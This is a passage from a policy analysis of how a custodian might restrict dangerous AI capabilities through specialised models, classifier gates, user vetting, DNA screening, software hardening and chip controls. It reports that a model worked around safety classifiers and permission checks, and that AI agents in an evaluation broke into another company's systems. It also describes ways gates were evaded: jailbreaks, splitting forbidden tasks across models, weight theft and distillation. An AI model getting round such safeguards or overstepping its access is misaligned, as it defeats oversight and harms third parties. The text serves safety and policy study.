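The best-known plan for avoiding general-purpose systems is Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued that AI could reach superhuman ability through a growing collection of specialised systems, each with a limited task, which he called comprehensive AI services. One service might translate documents, another design circuits and another check proofs. Together they could do everything expected of a general AI, including developing new services, but no single system would have all of those abilities or pursue long-term goals of its own.

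Specialised models would suit a narrow mandate. A custodian could license a service that designs proteins and ignore one that translates contracts. Inspection would also be easier, because inspectors could compare what a system does with its intended task. The ability to plan a network attack would stand out in a translation service but not in a general model.

Later proposals limit AI in other ways. *Keep the Future Human* would regulate systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy most strictly, and tools that lack one of the three less strictly. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions with a stated degree of uncertainty, but would not act in the world or have goals.

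Limiting autonomy helps with some of the four capabilities more than others. A system that only answers questions cannot carry out a long network attack by itself. It could still explain how to alter a virus, and a person could follow the instructions. Even if the system had no goals, a custodian of biological design would therefore need limits on what it knows or whom it answers.

The main objection to specialised systems is that general models are cheaper and more useful. A company can train one model and sell it for thousands of purposes, and what the model learns from one subject often helps with another. Customers' problems rarely fit within a single subject. In 2023 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft found that GPT-4, with carefully designed prompts, scored 90.2% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine. The writer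 Gwern Branwen argued similarly in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that can act will outcompete systems that only advise, because they save their users work and can learn from their actions.

Defenders of specialised systems can reply that general models are not the best choice for every task. The specialised system AlphaFold solved a problem that no chatbot could, predicting the shapes of proteins. A small model is also cheaper to run on a task that a company repeats millions of times. Prices also depend partly on the law, and more customers would choose specialised models if general ones required costly licences and inspections.

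This reply is convincing for well-defined tasks with plenty of data. It is weaker for open-ended work, such as running a software project, where the customer wants a system that can handle whatever comes up. A developer could use a general model to train specialised ones, but somebody would still have to build and guard the general model. If the custodian alone could do that, the plan would amount to exclusive operation.

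Drexler's plan poses another problem for a custodian of AI research because it relies on services that automate the development of other services. A custodian with sole authority over that work would control how the whole economy got new AI systems, even if every finished service were harmless.

### Dangerous models far from the frontier

Specialised models far from the frontier can also be dangerous. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug company described an experiment with software that designed new medicines. The software normally penalised molecules that it predicted would be toxic, and the researchers changed it to reward toxicity. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be more toxic. The team made none of them, and producing a nerve agent takes materials and skill that the software did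 not supply. But the design step needed neither a frontier model nor an unusual amount of computing power.

In another example, Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model as persuasive as a much larger one by adding a system to choose its replies. A custodian could control every frontier model and still miss both systems. To catch them, it would have to define its mandate by what a model can do, and look for dangerous models in drug companies and university laboratories that have never trained a general-purpose model.

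## Restricting dangerous uses at deployment

Filtering, unlearning and removable modules all take the dangerous capability out of the copy that the public uses. A developer can instead leave training unchanged and restrict who may use the finished model, and for what. If these restrictions work on a hosted service, premise 2 of the collapse argument fails for hosted models, because the developer can withhold the capability without removing it. A custodian could then supervise the restrictions without regulating training.

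### How a gate works

A complete gate has five parts:

1. An identity check links each account to a real person or organisation.
2. A classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers, looks for restricted subjects.
3. When the classifier flags a request, the service refuses it or passes it to a weaker model, called a fallback.
4. The company keeps logs, which help it find attacks spread over many requests.
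5. Vetted users, such as security teams, get access with some of the restrictions lifted.

Anthropic uses a gate of this kind for its most capable products. In June 2026 it released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 is for general use, and classifiers stop it from doing high-risk work. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights, but Anthropic lifts some of the safeguards and offers it only to selected partners. The first partners were members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. Version 5.1 followed as a similar pair in September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another in November.

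The system card for the first pair, Anthropic's report on its safety tests, describes how the gate screens for cyberattacks. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations, checks all traffic. It sends suspicious conversations to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. Anthropic trained this classifier on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks invented by automated systems, and gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because they make widespread abuse possible.

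When a classifier blocks a request in the chat app, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the app tells the user. Developers who use Fable 5 in their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic can also lift one restriction at a time. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), vetted biologists would get a version that drops the biology safeguards but keeps the cyber safeguards. Removable modules offer similar flexibility, but a model gated by classifiers still contains all the dangerous knowledge.

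Keeping logs has been harder. In June Anthropic required 30-day retention of all traffic on these models, partly to catch attacks that can't be detected from a single request. After customers complained, it designed a system that keeps the data in cloud storage controlled by the customer, whose own staff do any human review by default. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* adds that eligible customers can use the model with no retention until that system is ready. A custodian who relied on logs to find slow attacks would have none to check for those customers.

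### What the gate withholds

Anthropic published no separate cyber scores for Fable 5. The classifiers fired consistently on every cyber test, so Opus 4.8 did the work and the results were nearly the same as its own. The effect of the gate is therefore roughly the difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, which varies greatly from one task to another:

| Task | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Opus 4.8 |
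|---|---|---|
| Turning known Firefox crashes into working exploits | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Finding a crash in open-source programs without hints | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The gate blocks most of the model's ability to write exploits but much less of its ability to find flaws. CyberScoop pointed out that users who got all their security answers from Opus 4.8 would still have impressive, though not unique, capabilities.

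The classifiers may also act late. In a test of exploiting Chrome's JavaScript engine, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the stronger model had already had some time to work on the problem.

In September Anthropic loosened the restrictions to let Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws. The gate still blocks exploit writing and searches of compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. Anthropic reasons that defenders have the source code and attackers often don't. This reasoning is weaker for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. But blocking source-code searches would have withheld little capability, since the less restricted Opus 5 crashed 79.4% of the programs in an open-ended search for flaws, while Mythos 5.1 crashed 78.7%.

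### Getting round the gate

Anthropic attacked Fable 5's safeguards using a version of another Claude model without the usual refusals. This attacker could try to steer the conversation up to 400 times and could go back whenever the gate blocked it. It completed 73% of a set of short hacking tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts, totaling roughly 1,000 hours of work, without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks most or all hacking tasks. Two attempts succeeded on single tasks. However, the contestants were attacking Opus 4.8 behind a similar gate, and they could not automate their attacks through a direct connection or go back after a block.

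The UK's AISI got further with Fable 5 itself. Within a few hours its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. About two days later they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to carry out a complete one. AISI was still working on the method when Anthropic released the model.

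A custodian would need testers of this quality with a legal right to test, because access that depends on a company's consent can end just as a model becomes more dangerous. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI took no part in pre-release testing of the next version.

Deployment restrictions are harder to enforce when a user splits a forbidden task into pieces that look harmless. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and got no complete exploit from it alone. In ten sessions, its testers did not reveal their overall aim and asked only for things the rules allow, such as fixes, explanations and small utilities. Four of those sessions ended with a working exploit, after a weaker model supplied the steps that made the material dangerous.

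Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well without help. If so, the testers gained little, because the exploits targeted publicly documented flaws. But the gate classified the pieces correctly under its rules, so a more accurate classifier would not have solved the problem. To detect the attack, the company would need to connect requests from different conversations, and it could not see what the attacker did with another company's model.

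A custodian must also decide which safeguard failures matter. In June Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several flaws, which its safeguards should have prevented, and to demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic proposes to grade jailbreaks on how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they unlock, how much work it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily others can obtain them. By that standard the Amazon jailbreak was minor. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests.

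### How rare harm produces wrongful blocks

If harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks mostly benign ones. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the benign ones. It would block 990 harmful requests and about 500,000 benign ones. The 0.5% is about the rate of wrongful refusals that *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives for an earlier Anthropic classifier system. The other assumptions are invented for illustration.

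| | Requests per day | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Benign | 99,999,000 | 499,995 | 99,499,005 |

Of 500,985 blocks, 499,995 are wrongful, or 99.8%. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of harmful requests the classifier catches and f the share of benign requests it flags, the general formula is

wrongful share of blocks = (1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + pd]

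If the classifier's false-alarm rate fell tenfold, to 0.05%, 98% of blocks would still stop benign requests. For half of the blocks to be justified, the classifier could flag only about one benign request in 100,000. A custodian therefore can't treat a block as evidence of bad intent, and it would need many investigators to follow up on every block.

The ten harmful requests that get through matter too. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from each failure and a company can close the account. But the calculation shows why a gate needs logs and identity checks as well as a classifier.

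Anthropic chose to accept many wrongful blocks by setting the classifiers to catch requests that were probably harmless. This safety margin was wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The fallback took over in fewer than 5% of sessions, a figure more informative than the refusal rates in the system cards. For example, Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign test requests sent directly to the model and 0.34% of those sent in the chat app, but Anthropic ran those tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production.

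A fallback makes a wrongful block less harmful because the user still gets an answer. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argued that the realistic alternative to a gated Fable was Opus for every request, not an ungated Mythos. That is a good defence of the gate for most customers, but a few professions bear almost all of the burden.

The restrictions affected biologists most. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. One reason was an exercise in which teams pairing biologists with AI experts used Mythos 5 to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist did better than all three teams with one. Six teams are too few to show that the model can replace specialists, but the result explains why Anthropic no longer trusted a filter aimed only at known weapons.

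In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday health and classroom questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that Fable 5 was still unusable for professional biology research and drug development, because requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. The difficulty is partly that beneficial research can involve dangerous pathogens and toxins. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

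### Checking who is asking

A classifier can assess a request but not the user's reason for making it. Wybitul gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but someone altering a virus to escape immunity could also use it. Because an attacker can invent a convincing reason for asking, Wybitul proposes that the service rely on facts about the user that are hard to fake.

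Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and set the check for each. In biology, for example, basic knowledge would stay open to everyone, gene-editing protocols would require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. The service would refuse requests in the restricted categories by default. If the classification was uncertain, the service could allow an answer but record more information or send it for review.

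Wybitul argues that if companies require verification only for questions their models now refuse, legitimate users can only gain. Extending the checks to questions that models now answer would burden users, but perhaps not much. Wybitul estimates that pathogen biology accounts for 0.85% of queries, so even a badly designed system that required verification for every pathogen biology query would not affect the rest.

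The checks vary in difficulty. Wybitul puts a commercial identity check at under two dollars per user, but biosafety certificates don't exist everywhere, so honest researchers in some countries could lose access. Linking real names to questions also creates a record that someone could leak or use for surveillance. A check must also establish the specific fact that the restriction depends on. When the US government barred foreign nationals from the two new Claude models in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it had to suspend both models for everyone.

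OpenAI and Anthropic have built simpler versions of this idea. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals who proved their identity could use its models for defensive security work, and companies could apply on behalf of their teams. In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model fine-tuned to refuse fewer security requests, for users who had passed further checks. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. In September it offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations while it discussed wider access with the government.

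OpenAI's approach can reach more defenders, since an individual can apply without belonging to a selected organisation. But a criminal with a clean record could pass the identity check. Anthropic's narrower selection is safer against such people but leaves out more of the small companies and volunteers who maintain widely used software.

Vetting users also reduces the number of legitimate requests the classifier blocks. If verified specialists account for 60% of the wrongful blocks in the earlier example, exempting them cuts wrongful blocks from about 500,000 a day to 200,000 without letting any unverified attacker through. Even then, 99.5% of the remaining blocks would be wrongful.

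### Gates for AI research and persuasion

Fable 5 also has a gate for AI research, including work such as building pretraining software, connecting chips for large training runs and designing AI chips. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At first, users could not see when the gate was acting. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised after criticism and made it visible. Flagged requests now go to an Opus model, as requests flagged by the other gates do.

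This restriction is narrow because Anthropic wants most AI research to continue. It makes Fable 5 less useful to a rival laboratory but does not limit the general programming and experimental skills that automated AI research mostly depends on. A developer's own researchers may be the users who most need supervision for this capability, but the restriction does not apply to Anthropic's researchers, who used Mythos 5 extensively before its release.

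The new classifiers do not cover persuasion. Anthropic instead relies largely on training the model to refuse deceptive work. In one test, Mythos 5.1 helped write messages for a social media campaign but declined to produce a posting schedule and false account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. A gate can detect that kind of concealment more easily than a persuasive message, which may be identical to one from an honest campaign. A gate could therefore hinder covert influence operations, but not persuasion in general.

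### Open weights, theft and use inside the company

A classifier can block dangerous requests only if they pass through it, and users of an open-weight model can run the model without one. Restricting one company's model therefore protects the public only until an open-weight model becomes equally dangerous.

How long that takes depends on the measure. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the best models by about three months on average. In April 2026, Millidge forecast a lag of about a year for hacking. A coding comparison suggests a shorter gap. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in October 2026, while Anthropic reported 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 in September. Different companies ran the tests, and one coding benchmark is weak evidence about biology or exploits. Still, a custodian should plan for a lead of months rather than years.

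That lead helps more against some dangers than others. A software company can use it to repair flaws before attackers have the same tools. Nobody can make people immune to a new virus in a few months, so a delay is much less useful against biological threats unless governments can also control materials or prepare vaccines.

Deployment restrictions also don't stop anyone who steals the model's weights. Anthropic acknowledges that a determined, highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights, but it does not believe such attackers are prioritising the attempt. Because Fable, the public product, shares its weights with Mythos, the restricted one, anyone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos.

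A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the model, by training another model on its answers (distillation). Anthropic uses classifiers to look for this, and Fable 5.1 blocks one known technique for extracting the model's reasoning on new accounts. But every useful answer can help train another model, so deployment restrictions can slow distillation but not fully prevent it.

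Finally, restricting customers' access doesn't prevent incidents during a company's own testing and use of its model, which begin before any customer has it. Staff need versions without safeguards to measure what the model can do, and they also use the model in their own work. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company's systems. Through internal monitoring, Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish its users' tasks, not pursuing an aim of its own.

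### Which hosts a custodian must control

A host is any organisation that runs a model's weights and answers requests. The host may not be the developer. For example, customers can also reach Fable 5.1 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. As with filtering, one company's restrictions achieve little if an equally capable model is available elsewhere without them.

However, the mandate need not extend to the hosts of every model. Anthropic tests how much a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, and the mandate could use a similar test. A host would need a gate only if its model can give dangerous help that people can't already get from an ungated model. Opus 4.8 could stand in for Fable 5 on hacking requests because Anthropic considered Opus 4.8's help acceptable. As open models improve, more of the older hosted models would fall outside the mandate.

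To apply this rule, the custodian must have the power to inspect and test every frontier model, since a general score is not enough to identify the dangerous ones. For models that exceed the limit, it would also need the power to approve the gate before release, retest it and see enough of the logs to investigate attacks. It could leave companies free to choose what they train and to sell everything the gate permits. It would not need to be the sole operator of any model unless it believed that no company could guard the weights.

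Regulating internal use would require the custodian to oversee more of the company's work. Testing would have to begin before release, and someone outside the team using the model would have to monitor what it did. These duties could still apply only to dangerous models, but inspectors would need access to a developer's research systems as well as its public service.

Open weights pose the hardest choice, because anyone with enough chips can host a model once its weights are published. A custodian could require approval to publish models above the limit, but this would restrict open frontier models even when most of their uses are harmless. Otherwise, it would have to accept that its gates stop working once an open model matches the gated models. A national custodian might have to accept this if the open model came from abroad.

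## Controlling physical materials and vulnerable targets

A gate cannot stop someone who runs a dangerous model on their own chips. But that person may still need materials, equipment or a vulnerable target to do harm, and a government can guard those without regulating AI. If it can guard them well enough, premise 3 of the collapse argument fails. These controls would also work against people who use a stolen model, a small model that no custodian is watching, or no AI at all.

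How much these controls help depends on what the user lacks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that AI can help design an experiment without supplying the materials, and write propaganda without supplying an audience. The same model is more dangerous when a well-equipped laboratory uses it than when a beginner does.

### How suppliers screen orders for DNA

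A virus is a stretch of genetic code in a protein shell, and the code for many viruses is freely available online. Turning that code into a physical virus usually takes synthetic DNA, which specialist companies make to order. A careful supplier handles an order in four steps:

1. The customer submits a sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T, with a name and a delivery address.
2. Software compares the sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
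3. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA, for example by looking at their employer, publications and any sanctions against them.
4. If either check raises a concern, a specialist reviews the order and may question the customer. The supplier then ships the DNA, refuses the order or reports it to the authorities, and keeps a record.

Free software can compare sequences cheaply, but checking customers costs more. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress, cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check cost $1.18. A typical order for a whole gene costs $70 to $210.

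The guide reports a review, conducted with research partners, of more than 200 other points at which a government could intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets. None looked as promising as synthetic DNA. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it, whereas people can make many other laboratory supplies at home. An order for DNA also gives some indication of its purpose, unlike an order for pipettes. Only about 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA, and roughly 70% of them are in the United States, China and the EU.

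### What the law requires in 2026

The White House issued a new policy on screening synthetic DNA orders on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software and maintain the list of dangerous sequences. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

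The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who receive no federal research money, and a later president could withdraw it, as has happened before. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government began with voluntary guidance in 2010 and later made screening a condition of funding, but a 2025 executive order reversed that requirement. NTI wants Congress to merge two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier.

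Britain relies on voluntary screening guidance that the government published in October 2024. In August 2026, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported that ministers were considering legislation, possibly an amendment to existing laws that would make screening compulsory.

The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would impose EU-wide screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for machines that make DNA, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. Ministers were still debating the Act in June, when Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026) reported a disagreement over a part unrelated to these duties.

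Compulsory screening has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for it, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The manufacturers have a commercial reason to support it, because companies that screen currently compete against companies that avoid the cost.

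American rules may also change practice abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign suppliers may start screening to keep access to the American market. IFP found that at least one supplier, in Germany, adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

### Gaps in screening

Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the new policy but warned that someone could split a dangerous sequence into fragments too short for it to cover. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, also quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who pointed out that people can alter existing DNA without ordering any. IFP considers live pathogens a chokepoint of comparable importance because someone who already has a pathogen doesn't need to build its genome.

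Lowering the minimum length would bring in many more companies, since up to five times as many make short fragments as make whole genes. It is also harder to tell what a short fragment is for. Screening software can handle some of them, but suppliers would have to share information to detect an order split among several of them, and work on a clearinghouse for this has only begun.

Benchtop synthesisers let laboratories make DNA themselves instead of ordering it from a supplier. The American policy requires new machines to refuse any job that an approved screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gronvall noted that it does not apply to machines already in laboratories. The government encourages manufacturers to offer to buy those back but does not require it. The machines are still few and most useful for short sequences, so requiring screening now would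 be far easier than altering thousands of more powerful machines later. IFP argues in a separate report that cryptography would make secure screening possible even on machines with no internet connection.

Contract research companies and automated "cloud" laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, could become another gap. A beginner who cannot grow cells could pay one to do it. But these businesses see more of a customer's plan than a DNA supplier does, because they receive the instructions for the experiment as well as the materials. A government could require them to check their customers and the customers' procedures without examining any AI model the customers had consulted.

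Researchers have also used AI-designed sequences to test screening software, and developers have since patched the tools. Some developers are building software that predicts what a sequence would do, so that screening depends less on whether the sequence resembles a known threat. IFP considers such software necessary in the long run but less urgent than persuading or forcing more suppliers to screen.

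DNA can also come from abroad. In *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, Atanda (2026) pointed out that American border agents can seize suspect biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

### How much protection incomplete screening gives

IFP's goal for 2030 is that more than 80% of suppliers screen their orders and customers, and that 90% correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. At those rates, if a buyer chose a supplier at random, the order would have a 72% chance of being caught (0.8 × 0.9) and a 28% chance of succeeding.

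The buyer may also try again after a refusal. Let s be the chance that a single order succeeds, and q the chance that a refusal ends the attempt, either because the buyer gives up or because the police intervene. The chance of eventually succeeding is

s / [1 − (1 − s)(1 − q)]

With s = 28%, the results are:

| Chance that a refusal ends the attempt | Chance of eventually getting the DNA |
|---|---|
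| 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 90% | 30% |

Reporting refused orders to the police therefore matters as much as refusing them. IFP's fuller model also accounts for people who never place an order because they fear being caught. In that model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% adds almost no protection, but protection improves quickly once coverage passes 50% or 60%.

These estimates assume that the buyer cannot tell which suppliers screen. IFP therefore advises against publishing lists of those that do. But under the American policy, researchers need to know which suppliers are certified so that they can buy from them. A law that required every supplier to screen would remove most of this problem.

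The deterrent effect is the least certain part of the case for screening. IFP's guide compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police recover stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one. But a city can tolerate the remaining thefts, while a single engineered pandemic could kill millions. Nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, so there are no data on how many people screening would deter. Employees of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, wrote the guide, so they have some reason to be optimistic.

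A buyer who gets the DNA must still assemble it and produce a working virus. Most beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could not have done this, even with the best models of the time. As models get better at helping with laboratory work, screening will have to provide more of the protection.

### Repairing software before attackers reach it

Cyberattacks require no special material, only a computer, an internet connection and a target with a flaw. No government can keep computers and internet connections away from criminals. The closest equivalent to DNA screening is to harden the targets, mainly by finding and repairing flaws before attackers use them.

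Someone first has to find a flaw, confirm it is real and report it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything else and release it. Everyone who uses the software then has to install the new version. AI has made the search for flaws much faster, but the later work still depends heavily on people, many of whom are volunteers.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, shows the resulting imbalance. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), in Infosecurity Magazine, reported on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4% of these 5,083 flaws were marked as fixed.

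That figure may understate the benefit, since repairs can take time to appear in a ledger, and maintainers may have fixed the most dangerous flaws first. But a repair protects nobody until users install it. Hospitals and factories often keep equipment for decades, sometimes long after its manufacturer has stopped issuing updates.

AI can also help with repairs. CSIS reports that automated systems in a competition run by DARPA, a US military research agency, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced patches for 11. That ratio is much better than Glasswing's, but writing a patch is easier than getting a busy maintainer to check and release it. AI can also limit the damage from an intrusion. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

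CSIS concludes that governments should not restrict cyber-capable AI too heavily, and should make sure defenders get it before attackers do. This supports giving vetted defenders early access, but that access is of little use if software maintainers can't keep up with the vulnerability reports. A custodian of offensive cyber capabilities might do more good by paying maintainers than by closely supervising one more model.

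Millions of organisations own vulnerable computers and each decides when to update them, so hardening does not give the custodian a single point of control. Hardening weakens premise 3 but does not defeat it, because some flaws will remain open when an equally capable open-weight model is released. The custodian can at best hope to make those flaws fewer and less serious.

### Policing the channels of persuasion

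A persuasive message has no effect until it reaches people. Someone who wants to influence an election can buy advertisements, run social media accounts or send messages directly, and governments can regulate all three without regulating AI models.

Advertising rules can require political advertisers to reveal who paid, and are fairly easy to enforce because the platform has a contract with the advertiser and a record of the payment. But much propaganda is free to distribute. Facebook told Congress in 2017 that about 11 million Americans had seen advertisements bought by a Russian influence operation, while up to 126 million might have seen its unpaid posts.

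Account verification covers unpaid posts as well. If a platform links each account to a phone number or identity document, running thousands of false accounts becomes harder and more expensive. This would limit operations that use AI to imitate a crowd of independent citizens, but it would do little about a real person who uses AI to make their posts more persuasive.

These measures can also restrict honest political speech. From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of one internet company. The Constitutional Court struck down the verification rule the following year as a violation of free speech. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) that a state could not ban anonymous campaign leaflets.

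Advertising rules can restrict more than lawmakers intend. When EU rules on the transparency and targeting of political advertising took effect in October 2025, Meta and Google stopped selling political advertisements in the EU. The law had not banned these advertisements, but campaigners with honest messages lost an important way of reaching voters.

Officials can apply rules about false identities and hidden payments without judging whether an argument is misleading, so these rules are easier to defend than rules about what people may say. A custodian that tried to remove persuasive AI-written messages would have to judge political speech, and could easily favour the government that appointed it.

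Distribution controls also miss the kind of persuasion for which the evidence is best. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people changed their minds after talking directly to a chatbot. A company whose chatbot answers voters' questions already has an audience, so regulators have no separate distribution channel to control. They would have to examine how the chatbot behaves, though this need not involve controlling how anyone trains a frontier model.

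### Computing hardware as a chokepoint for AI research

Automated AI research produces better AI, so there is no pathogen to intercept or outside target to harden before the dangerous result exists. The only large physical input to this research is the specialised chips on which AI systems run experiments and train new models.

The supply of these chips is even more concentrated than the supply of DNA. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A government that controlled a few factories could limit how much AI research anyone did.

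However, a chip supplier cannot tell from an order what the buyer will use the chips for. A DNA supplier can read each sequence and decide whether to supply it, but a chip supplier knows only who is buying and how many chips they want. The buyer could use the same chips to train a medical model one month and run automated AI research the next, or rent them to someone else.

A custodian could try to withhold chips from automated AI research alone in three ways, each of which would give it power over all frontier AI. It could refuse to sell to every organisation capable of such research, but those are the companies that build frontier models. It could sell them chips on condition that they did other work, but it would then have to monitor their data centres to check that they complied. Or it could ration large quantities of chips, either directly or by limiting training computation, but this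 would restrict frontier models for every purpose.

A very small experiment might escape all these controls. In Epoch AI's test of automated research, Owen and Bye gave models 3,000 hours of chip time, which a server with eight chips can supply in about 16 days. To catch work on that scale, the custodian would have to watch university laboratories and ordinary businesses too. If it watched only the largest data centres, it could still slow the research that needs the most computation, but its authority would cover the whole frontier. Premise 3 therefore holds for AI research.

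### When a chokepoint leaks

Biological design is the only one of the four capabilities with a material chokepoint of its own, but one failure there could be catastrophic. Screening is safer when combined with controls on models. For example, if those controls kept 90% of would-be attackers from getting useful help, and the other 10% had a 30% chance of getting the DNA, only 3% would get both. This assumes the two barriers fail independently. In practice, someone skilled enough to get round one is more likely to get round the other, so the true figure would be higher.

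Failures in cyber defence are more frequent but usually less severe. A computer without the latest update may lead to one victim, while a flaw in widely used software can expose thousands of organisations at once. The custodian therefore has good reason to delay access to the most capable models until maintainers have fixed that software, even if many smaller flaws remain.

Controls on propaganda will always miss some of it, because anyone with a real account can still post. A few extra persuasive messages do little harm, so governments can accept many failures to avoid restricting honest speech. A few smuggled chips would likewise add little to the computing power of a large AI research laboratory. A hidden data centre would matter much more, and to rule one out the custodian would need to know where most of the world's advanced chips are.

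## Pathogen lists and dual-use research rules as precedents

The law has to define whatever a custodian guards. American biosecurity rules are the best-developed attempt to do this for a dangerous part of a general science. Since 1996 the government has kept a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents, and controlled how laboratories obtain them. Since 2012 it has also regulated dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The list of agents has shrunk, while the research rules have expanded from covering 15 agents to covering any microbe or toxin that can cause harm.

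### How the select agent list works

In 1995 a microbiologist bought three vials of plague bacteria after lying about why he wanted them. He was convicted of mail and wire fraud, and the case drew attention to how easily people could get such bacteria legally. In 1996 Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services to list dangerous agents and register the laboratories that transferred them. The Federal Select Agent Program now runs the list, and its own account of its history begins with the 1995 case.

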